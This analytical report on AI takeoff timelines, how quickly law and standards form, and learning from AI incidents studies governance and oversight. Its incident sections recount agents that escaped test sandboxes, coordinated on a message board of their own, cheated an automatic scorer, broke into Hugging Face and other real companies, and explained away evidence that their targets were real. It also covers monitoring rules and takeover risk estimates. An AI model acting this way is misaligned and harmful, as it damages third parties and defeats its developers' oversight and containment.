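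Evidence on how much AI speeds up individual researchers is poor. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff used emoji reactions to report an average speedup of about 12 times on their own work from the best internal model. Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to her estimate of ten. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, with good reason. Reviewing an earlier Anthropic staff survey, METR (2026) objected to its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited previous research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. After a different Anthropic survey gave a figure of 4, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company what question the staff had answered and how long they had spent on it.

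People also confuse speed with value. A programmer who uses AI to write a dashboard in ten minutes that would once have taken a day might report an enormous speed-up, even though nobody would have spent a day on it. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in its own survey.

Controlled trials probably understate how much AI speeds up work. A METR trial in which developers did some tasks with AI and some without found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. But developers had become reluctant to work without AI, and METR (2026) quotes one who admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 by hand. The trial therefore missed the tasks on which AI helped most. Since surveys probably overstate the gain, the true speed-up probably lies somewhere in the wide range between 1.2 and 12 times.

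### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. It regularly revises its forecasts. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, dated 16 August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported that their dates had moved only slightly and that they were somewhat more confident in them. They judged that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the speed in their scenario. Their median dates for an automated coder, a system that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers, were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. All three forecasts assumed that companies would go as fast as they technically could.

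Less than three months later they had changed their minds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's estimates to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast (about 2^0.8), which put the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of the three, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

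Their November forecast concerns a more demanding milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, defined roughly as the point where a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All the forecasters now think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

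They reached these dates by several routes:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty |
| Extend the labour gains that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing labour gain from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
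| Run their full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because every row depends on data from Anthropic or on METR's reading of it. If the true overall speed-up is 1.4 times, or if Tadepalli is right about AI's share, all the dates should probably be later. Lifland and colleagues admit that they published in a hurry and have not settled why their August model was so wrong, and their model could also miss in the other direction. Still, excitable forecasters alone don't explain the error. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt, who had publicly questioned high productivity figures, had expected a speed-up of just 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

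In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who in 2018 made the best-known argument for a slow takeoff, gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers race ahead without precautions that would slow them down. Christiano now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but spoke as a private citizen. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano's reasons included METR's findings and the hundreds of mathematical results that AI had produced in about a month.

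If superintelligence arrived in 2027, world output would still be growing by only a few per cent a year. Output could then double over four years before it first doubled in one, as his old test requires, only if the economy took years to respond. His odds nonetheless mean he thinks superintelligence within a year is less likely than not.

Others put the dates later. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat less than 50% likely, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) describes a discussion between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and he gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo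 puts that chance above 50%. Neither thinks this difference is very large, and both want a plan in case the explosion happens soon. Even on Erdil's estimate, officials would face a one-in-five chance that the most important rules of the decade have to be in place within about two years.

### Does slow adoption also slow the AI companies?

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the leading argument against a sudden transformation. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously without becoming something like a separate species. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

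Their argument about speed depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy. A new capability affects most people only when organisations put it to use, and organisations change slowly. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system has to retrain its staff, connect the system to its records, satisfy its regulator and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Factory owners took decades to reorganise production around electric motors that already worked. If AI spreads like this, a model could become far more capable in a year while hospitals, courts and schools changed only a little, and the institutions that regulate them would have time to learn from early mistakes. The slowing growth of AI companies' revenue, a puzzle that Patel raised with Christiano alongside METR's estimate, is consistent with this.

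An AI company faces some organisational friction when it uses its own model for research, but much less than a hospital does. Its staff already work in software, many of their experiments produce a machine-readable score, and they don't need a regulator's approval to try a new internal tool. They can also start using the model as soon as it is good enough to help, months before customers can.

In response to a chart in which Anthropic showed how much of its research Claude was leading, Narayanan argues that handing over a task is different from automating it, that automating a task is different from automating a whole process, and that automating a process is different from speeding up progress. Programmers have already been through the early stages. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, he notes, but they still need people, they release software only moderately faster, and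 it remains unclear how much users have gained. Similarly, individual scientists have become more productive while collective scientific progress has slowed by most measures. If everyone relies on similar models, their ideas may also become more alike.

He expects people to keep the work between tasks, such as deciding which question is worth asking, because nobody can specify it well enough to hand it over. Anthropic's chart still showed nothing at the highest level of automation. He thinks this human bottleneck also helps people stay in control, and that regulators would do better to target a fully closed loop, in which AI improves AI without people, than to limit computing power.

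METR's estimate measures how fast the models improved, so it is evidence that more automation led to faster progress at one company or more, a step that Narayanan thinks people take for granted. It cannot show that the human bottleneck has gone, because the index covers the well-specified tasks that he already expects AI to take over. If people still have to judge what to try next, the research labour that each better model adds should start to level off once AI does almost everything that people can specify, and the feedback loop would fade. If models acquire that judgement too, the only remaining limits are chips and harder problems. Lifland and colleagues call this ability research taste, and they forecast a superhuman researcher in mid-2027 by simply extending its recent trend.

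Slow diffusion also protects people only from harms that spread through adoption, such as job losses and bad automated medical decisions. A model that escapes its developer's control or is stolen can do harm before employers or hospitals adopt it. Regulators, courts and standards bodies would also adopt AI at the slow pace that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, while the companies they oversee worked with models that nobody else had used yet.

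## How long do laws, standards and norms take to form?

People worried that technology was changing faster than the law long before AI. In the late 1990s Larry Downes, an American writer on technology and business, proposed a "law of disruption": technology changes exponentially, while social, political and economic systems change in small steps. Downes (2009) wrote in *Innovation and the Legal System* that crashes between innovation and the legal system were becoming more numerous and more deadly.

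*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) is a book about the pacing problem. In it, law professor Gary Marchant argues that many statutes assume circumstances won't change. In 1990, for example, the US Congress set increasingly strict requirements for states with too much ozone in their air. It based them on the ozone limit at the time, although the same law required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. When the agency changed the limit in 1997, the requirements no longer made sense, and a great deal of litigation followed. A 1958 ban on food additives that cause cancer in animals stayed out of date for longer. Legislators thought carcinogens were rare, but scientists later found that perhaps half of all chemicals cause some cancer in animals at very high doses. The courts refused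 to let regulators ignore trivial risks, and Congress only updated the law in 1996.

Marchant also thinks that legal institutions are slowing down. American agencies have to do more and more analysis before a new rule can survive a court challenge, and some have largely given up writing rules. Courts also take years. In 2001, a federal appeals court ruled on how Microsoft had treated its competitors six years earlier, and remarked that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry". Most of this evidence consists of striking cases and expert opinion, so it is good evidence that law sometimes lags badly, but not of how often it does.

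### Too early to know, too late to change

Faster lawmaking would not help a legislature that did not know what to prohibit. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), a post on Technology Liberation Front, a blog sceptical of regulation, quotes his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Once the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive.

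The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology gets harder to control as people and institutions adjust their behaviour around it and those who gain from it defend it. A hospital chain that has rebuilt its records and staffing around one AI model, for instance, will oppose a rule that would force it to switch the model off.

Superhuman agents could make the dilemma worse. Collingridge was thinking of technologies that become hard to control once people depend on them, which usually takes years. But an agent that evaded its developer could be hard to control before anyone had adopted it. Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies and decisions that they can easily correct. He called this property corrigibility, a word AI safety researchers now use for AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down.

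Acting early has drawbacks too. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that premature rules do more damage than further study because legal mistakes are hard to undo. Its example is the compute threshold, a rule that applies to any model trained with more than a set number of calculations. The EU AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. *The closing window for AI governance*, an analysis by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10^25 calculations in December 2023, when negotiators agreed the Act, would need only a twenty-seventh as many in December 2026, well below the threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change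 the threshold without a new law, so officials can fix this flaw if they keep revising the number.

### Eighty months from proposal to duty

Institutional lag has several stages. Officials have to recognise a problem and draft a response, and legislators have to adopt it. Companies and authorities then have to prepare before inspectors and courts can enforce the rule. The table below traces these stages for the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, credit assessment or policing.

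| Stage | What happened | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | From the Commission's first AI strategy (April 2018) to its white paper on regulating AI (February 2020) | 22 |
| Drafting | From the white paper to the proposed law (April 2021) | 14 |
| Adoption | From the proposal to publication of the final law (July 2024) | 39 |
| Preparation | From publication to the first high-risk duties (December 2027) | 41 |
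| Enforcement | Cannot start before December 2027 | – |

Negotiators agreed the text in December 2023, 32 months after the proposal. Finalising the wording and holding the last votes took another seven.

OpenAI released ChatGPT while legislators were negotiating the EU's AI Act. The 2021 proposal contained no specific duties for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, so legislators added some. The European Parliament adopted its version in June 2023, and the final duties applied from August 2025, 26 months later. The Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026. Of the Act's duties, these matter most for advanced agents. They arrived much sooner than the high-risk ones because legislators could add them to a bill already under negotiation.

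Companies were supposed to meet the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026, using technical standards that would spell out the law's general requirements in detail. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies to deliver these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The law firm CMS lists delayed standards and guidance among the practical problems behind the postponement.

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments, on 19 November 2025. Parliament and ministers adopted it in June 2026, and it came into force on 27 July. It moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI inside products such as machinery. The EU published the change nine days before the old deadline. The law firm Garrigues, in *AI Digital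 Omnibus Regulation has been published*, called this the very last minute. Companies that had prepared on time had already spent money to meet the old deadline.

The Centre for Future Generations had predicted that the Act would be difficult to amend, but the Omnibus entered into force only eight months after it was proposed. Legislators probably find it easier to agree to extend deadlines than to add duties. But the Omnibus also added a ban, after users of the chatbot Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people around the start of 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, describes it as a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent. It applied from 2 December 2026, less than a year after the scandal. The harm was vivid, most people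 already thought it was wrong, and once again legislators were already working on a bill that could include the new rule.

Enforcement adds further delay. The EU's data protection law applied from May 2018, and the first large fine, €50 million against Google in France, followed eight months later.

The first high-risk duties apply about 80 months after the April 2021 proposal. In that time, AI capability would double about 20 times if it doubled every four months, and about 11 times if it doubled every seven. METR has measured roughly these rates for the length of software task that AI agents can complete, with the faster rate in more recent years. These counts are only illustrative, because one rate may not hold for 80 months and some of the high-risk duties, such as keeping records, will also suit much stronger systems.

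### Shorter routes, and what they leave out

California's SB 53 took a year from introduction to taking effect. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in January 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September, and it applied from January 2026. The law requires the largest developers to publish a frontier safety framework and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks. Several companies had already published frameworks voluntarily, so the law largely made an existing practice compulsory, and nobody had to write a technical standard first. The process took 23 months counting from SB 1047, a more demanding bill that Wiener introduced in February 2024 and Newsom vetoed that September.

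New York's legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025 and passed it in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act's requirements are due to take effect in January 2027, 22 months after the bill's introduction.

Technical standards can take longer than either. In December 2016 the US standards agency NIST invited cryptographers to submit encryption methods that could withstand future quantum computers, and it published the first finished standards in August 2024. Experts spent much of that time attacking the candidates. In 2022 a researcher found a way to break one version of Rainbow, a finalist, in a weekend on a laptop. A few months later NIST kept another method, SIKE, for further study, and within weeks two cryptographers broke a version of it in about an hour on an ordinary computer. If NIST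 had hurried, it might have told banks and governments to rely on one of these methods. Experts would need to attack a standard for testing superhuman agents in a similar way, since an agent might find weaknesses that the testers missed. AI could speed up these attacks, but somebody would still have to check the results.

Professional norms can form much faster if their backers control something that others need. In September 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish a clinical trial only if the researchers had registered it publicly before enrolling patients, because researchers and drug companies could otherwise hide trials with unwelcome results. The condition covered trials that began after July 2005, and registrations in the main American database rose by 73% between May and October that year, without new legislation. The norm took hold ten months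 after the announcement, but the cancer researcher John Simes had proposed a public registry in 1986, eighteen years before the editors acted.

Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) recommends measures of this kind for AI. Soft law means codes of conduct, private standards and similar measures that courts cannot directly enforce. The journal editors succeeded because researchers need publications. In AI, cloud providers or insurers might have similar power over a small developer, but the largest companies own much of their computing hardware and could more easily refuse to comply.

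The next table shows the time from each measure's formal start to its first application, and how many times AI capability would double over that period.

| Measure | Start | Applies from | Months | Doublings at 7 months | Doublings at 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial registration norm | September 2004 | July 2005 | 10 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | 1.7 | 3 |
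| RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | April 2021 | December 2027 | 80 | 11 | 20 |
| Quantum-resistant encryption standards | December 2016 | August 2024 | 92 | 13 | 23 |

The quick measures mostly required people to disclose or register something. The slow ones had to define what counts as safe, which is also what a regulator would most need to know about a superhuman agent. A takeoff of a year or two could leave time for another law like SB 53, but not for one like the AI Act.

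### Does existing law already cover AI?

These timelines matter less if most of the necessary law already exists. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that it does, and that "however fast technology may move, the law must not chase it". He describes a cycle, repeated from the printing press through elevators to ChatGPT, in which people greet a new technology with wonder, then fear, then legislation. In his view, the resulting special laws tend to protect established companies and soon go out of date. General law on fraud, contract and tort (civil liability for harm, including negligence) does not depend on forecasts, because judges apply it to a particular dispute once the facts have emerged.

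Others agree with at least part of this. The legal scholar Joshua Fairfield, in *Runaway Technology*, thinks law can keep up and is often far ahead of technology. Technology Liberation Front's *Three Short Responses to the Pacing Problem* (2018) points out that only some of the accidents a technology makes possible ever happen, so regulators need flexible ways to deal with actual problems, not an answer to every imaginable one. *The Best AI Law May Be One That Already Exists*, from the American free-market think tank AEI, counts more than 500 federal rules, standards and other documents relevant to AI. It also treats waiting as valuable, because a regulator who waits can act later with better information. That value depends on how long it takes to act. If a rule takes 80 months to go from proposal to binding duty, a regulator who wants it in force by 2033 has to propose it in 2026, with the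 information available then.

The general law has an advantage in speed because it is already in force when a technology is invented. A company's lawyers can warn it about negligence claims on the day it releases an agent. The requirements of negligence law can also change without new legislation. In March 1928, tugs lost their barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast. Radio receivers would have brought warnings of the weather, but most tug owners had not yet adopted them. In 1932 a federal appeals court still held the tugs' owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. Similarly, a court could find an AI company negligent for skipping a safeguard that none of its rivals used. The judgment took four years, but other tug owners could see the risk of a lawsuit well before that.

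Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, objects to the image of a race between law and technology, which treats each as a single thing whose progress can be measured, but she thinks it contains an important insight. New technology lets people do new things, and this can cause four kinds of legal problem: the new conduct may need a special law, it may be unclear how an old rule applies to it, an old rule may cover too much or too little, or an old rule may have lost its purpose. She notes that people have disagreed about how serious these problems are for technologies from railways to the Internet.

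All four problems could arise with AI agents. It may be unclear whether a customer is bound by a contract that an agent signed against his wishes. A computer crime law that requires intent may not cover an agent that breaks into a network when no human meant it to. A rule that lets a bank accept a customer's voice as proof of identity loses its purpose when anyone can copy a voice. Training an agent that might escape its developer's control may require a special law. Bennett Moses suggests that legislatures set broad goals and leave the details to expert agencies, which can usually update rules faster, while judges interpret old rules according to their purpose. These measures should deal with many cases of unclear or badly fitting rules, though not within months.

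Updating even a well-established area of law, such as product liability, can take years. The EU's 1985 directive on defective products left it uncertain whether software counted as a product. The Commission proposed a replacement in September 2022, and the new rules, which clearly cover software and AI, apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, more than four years later.

Many gaps come from a lack of political will and would exist even if the technology stopped changing. Dickinson cites a list of more than 150 federal AI bills from a single two-year Congress, which passed no general rules for AI developers. In California, the legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. In the EU, the Commission proposed a second liability directive in September 2022 that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove fault, but abandoned it in 2025 because it saw no prospect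 of agreement. Frightened politicians could therefore move much faster than the table above suggests, perhaps with emergency laws. But people are just as unprotected when a legislature fails to act as when it can't act in time, and a takeoff inside a few companies might not frighten anyone until late.

The case for existing law is strongest for familiar harms. If a company's agent tricks pensioners out of their savings, the victims know they have lost money, they can find a defendant, and judges have handled fraud for centuries. The case is weaker where the facts no longer match what lawmakers had in mind. Kaminski (2023) argues in *Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene* that new uses of technology can change the setting policymakers pictured, and so undermine a law's goals even though its text stays the same. Negligence law is built around comparing a person's conduct with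 that of a reasonable person. An agent that deceives its own developer doesn't fit this comparison well, and the developer might argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did.

A scandal at a Californian fertility clinic in the 1990s is an example of such a mismatch. Patients accused three doctors of using their embryos without consent. Prosecutors believed they could not charge the doctors with theft because the law did not clearly treat embryos as property. The only doctor who stayed in the United States was convicted of mail fraud over insurance bills. California later made it a crime to use embryos without consent. Courts elsewhere had been willing to treat embryos as property, so general law could have covered the case if judges had done the same. Neither the patients nor the doctors could have known in advance whether judges would do so.

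Loss of control over a superhuman agent would be much harder for general law to deal with. Negligence law usually compensates people only after an injury, so a company that takes a terrible risk but injures nobody owes nothing. Damages also deter a company only up to the amount it can pay, and if the risk in Krueger's example, a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, came true, nobody would be left to sue. A court can sometimes stop a dangerous activity before it does harm, but the person asking has to demonstrate the danger, and outsiders know little about the models that companies keep internal.

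## Can society learn from AI incidents if new models arrive before the lesson is applied?

Negligence law mostly applies after an injury, to decide who should pay for it. Accident investigators also start from something that went wrong, but they try to work out how to stop it from happening again. Commercial aviation does this about as well as any industry, so it is a natural model for AI.

### How aviation learns

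On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, then set up a scheme for reporting near misses. NASA has run it since 1976, so the regulator doesn't learn who sent a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually avoids a fine or suspension, which gives pilots a good reason to report mistakes that nobody else saw.

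The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA, investigates airliner crashes. It can demand records and testimony, but it can't write rules or fine anyone. It recommends changes, and the FAA can make them binding through airworthiness directives, which airlines must follow to keep flying the aircraft.

Learning from an incident can take many years. In March 1991 a Boeing 737 crashed near Colorado Springs, killing all 25 people on board, and the NTSB could not establish the cause. Another 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in September 1994, killing 132. Then in June 1996 a 737 crew recovered from a similar loss of control and landed, which gave investigators an intact aircraft and pilots who could describe what had happened. The NTSB concluded in 1999 that the rudder could jam and move the opposite way from the pilot's command. In 2002 the FAA told airlines to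 fit a redesigned system within six years, which set the final deadline about 17 years after the first crash. The fix was still worthwhile because airliners stay in service for decades and many of the same 737s were still flying.

Learning about AI in this way presupposes five things:

1. The failure is survivable, so people are left to investigate it and change something.
2. Somebody notices it.
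3. It resembles the next failure.
4. The lesson reaches someone with the power to act on it.
5. The whole loop, from the failure to a changed practice, is shorter than the interval between model generations.

In 1974 the lesson was already known, but not to the pilots who needed it. The 737 investigation shows how long an industry can spend learning from an accident when its products change slowly.

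### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products, but it meant to keep the models off the internet. Some of them reached the internet anyway and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this.

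*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to work separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up themselves. About 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them. They had already worked out the answers by cheating, but wrongly expected the scorer to check how they got them.

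OpenAI dates the first signs to May. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team saw some of this activity around that time. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They blocked the known routes, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Within two days, agents had found another way onto the internet.

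The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, connected the two the next day and told the public on 21 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), dated 26 August, sets out new rules. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

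### The four Anthropic incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all cybersecurity tests that day and found three incidents the next day. In each incident, Anthropic had told a Claude model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

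Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it realised its target was real. Anthropic began notifying the organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything.

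In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 September, after searching about 481 million transcripts and finding no other case as serious.

Anthropic announced the new rules on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). When a model tries to leave a test environment, Anthropic's own monitors now block it, end the task and alert a person. The company also asked outside testers to check before each test that the environment is sealed, tell the model what is off limits, and watch the test as it runs.

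| Incident | Event | Discovery | Disclosure | New rules published | Loop time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 21 July | 26 August | 46 days |
| Anthropic, first three found | April to July | 24 July | 30 July | 31 August | Up to 5 months |
| Anthropic, fourth found | January | August | 9 September | 31 August | 7 to 8 months |

The loop time runs from the start of the event to the publication of new rules. For OpenAI, that would be 106 days, counted from the first note between agents in May.

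Once they knew what had happened, the two companies took about the same time to publish their rules. OpenAI published 37 days after connecting its agents to the break-in, and Anthropic published 38 days after finding the first three incidents. Both had stopped the tests almost immediately. Most of the difference in loop time comes from how long the failure went unnoticed, which was about a week for the Hugging Face break-in and at least six months for the January incident.

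### Was the loop faster than the models?

Between January and 9 September, Anthropic went from an early version of Opus 4.6 through Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 to Mythos 5.1, or about one new model every two months. OpenAI's 46-day loop would fit inside that interval, but the lesson of the January incident came several models late. Even OpenAI's loop may not have been fast enough for its own models. Fortune (2026) reported on 25 August, the day before the new rules, that OpenAI's upcoming model Astra had reached a threshold at which it might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own.

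A late lesson can still be useful if the next model has the same fault. Anthropic built a simulated version of its tests and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, so the lesson still applies to the newer models. Rules about sealing a test environment also apply to any model that runs in it. The fifth condition is therefore a little too strict, because a loop that is slower than model releases can still work if the faults change more slowly than the loop runs. The 737 had the same faulty rudder design for decades, but nobody knows how long a typical fault in an AI model lasts.

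Failures can also carry over into the next model before anyone learns from them. OpenAI trained the research model behind the Hugging Face attack while agents were already using the earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission, and before it had understood that failure. It found that unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the model.

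The same thing can happen with the checks on training. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments, the tasks on which its models practise, faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month to catch up, and flagged more than 10% for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. This was before Anthropic knew of any of the four incidents, and it suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to them. A pause like this is easier for one company than for an industry in a race.

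### A quick lesson can be the wrong one

OpenAI's fastest response in the affair took two days. Responders found the compromised service on 5 July, fixed the holes they knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. They had learned of one weakness in the software, but not that the agents were cooperating and would look for another. This was partly because the team that saw the message board in late May was not in charge of incident response, and the responders did not grasp the board's significance in July.

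Anthropic also corrected its first diagnosis. On 30 July it thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which had "arguably reasonably" believed they were in a simulation. Forty-one days later it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased. When researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said the systems were real after only about 1% of its actions. Adding hints that they were real made the model more likely to admit the possibility but barely changed what it did. It dropped its original plan only when the researchers inserted an explicit statement that it had reached the public internet.

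The two diagnoses call for different remedies. If the models were only misinformed, careful configuration and better instructions should be enough. If they tend to explain away evidence that would stop them, the company also has to change how it trains them. Anthropic still believes that a properly sealed environment would have prevented all four incidents. But researchers told Axios that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

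Aviation investigators handle this tension by reporting the facts before they settle the cause. The NTSB usually publishes preliminary facts within about a month, and takes a year or more to determine the cause. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed something similar for AI, with narrow early inquiries that give the public basic facts, followed by thorough ones. The thorough inquiries would require investigators to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data.

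Wijk and colleagues had some of this at OpenAI, but far from all of it. They spent six days on site. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded its own response to the incident, and could redact any non-public information. There was so much material that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also acknowledge weighing the risk that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. An NTSB investigator has less reason to worry about this because an airline can't refuse an investigation. Anthropic has since agreed to an eight-week METR inquiry with wider access, including to staff, who may share confidential information. This arrangement is better but still depends on the company's consent.

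### Who has to be told

Regulators can learn from incidents only if they hear about them. The EU and California already require AI developers to report some incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will from January 2027. Illinois has also passed a law that covers incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report |
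|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most advanced general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm, and 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an authority such as the police |
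| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

These deadlines are short compared with the rest of the loop. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, so a 72-hour limit would have expired on 23 July and California's 15 days on 4 August. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, sooner than any of these deadlines would have required. None of them would have revealed the January incident, because the company involved hadn't noticed it.

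The larger problem is which incidents must be reported. Mission Local reports that an official from California's emergency office told a state hearing on 10 August that SB 53 had not obliged OpenAI to report the hack, because it "did not meet the threshold". The law is mostly about catastrophes, which the California Assembly's analysis of the bill describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but only if they show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. So 700 agents can break into another company without triggering a report. California therefore collects the equivalent of aviation's crash reports but not its near-miss reports, which the scheme that followed the TWA accident was set up to gather.

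SB 53 also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The requirement covers models that the public never sees, but the company writes both the assessment and the summary. In Europe, it is uncertain how the reporting duty applies to a research model that a company never intends to sell.

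The hack changed OpenAI's position on SB 53, which the company had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 November, 120 days after OpenAI's disclosure, the state announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). That was more than three times as long as either company took to publish new rules after discovering its incidents, and the mandatory standards were still to come. The gap is partly reasonable, because a company can change its own procedures without consulting anyone, while a state has to hear objections.

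### Warning shots

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming incident, short of catastrophe, that could prompt a stronger response. OpenAI used the term for the Hugging Face incident, calling it a warning "for us and for the world".

The response was strong in several ways. Anthropic started its search two days after OpenAI's announcement, the kind of quick learning between companies that failed to happen between United and TWA in 1974. Other companies then disclosed incidents of their own. OpenAI paused some of its training, and both companies brought in outside investigators and told the public a good deal that they could have kept private. The summer of 2026 shows that AI companies can learn at least something from a failure within weeks.

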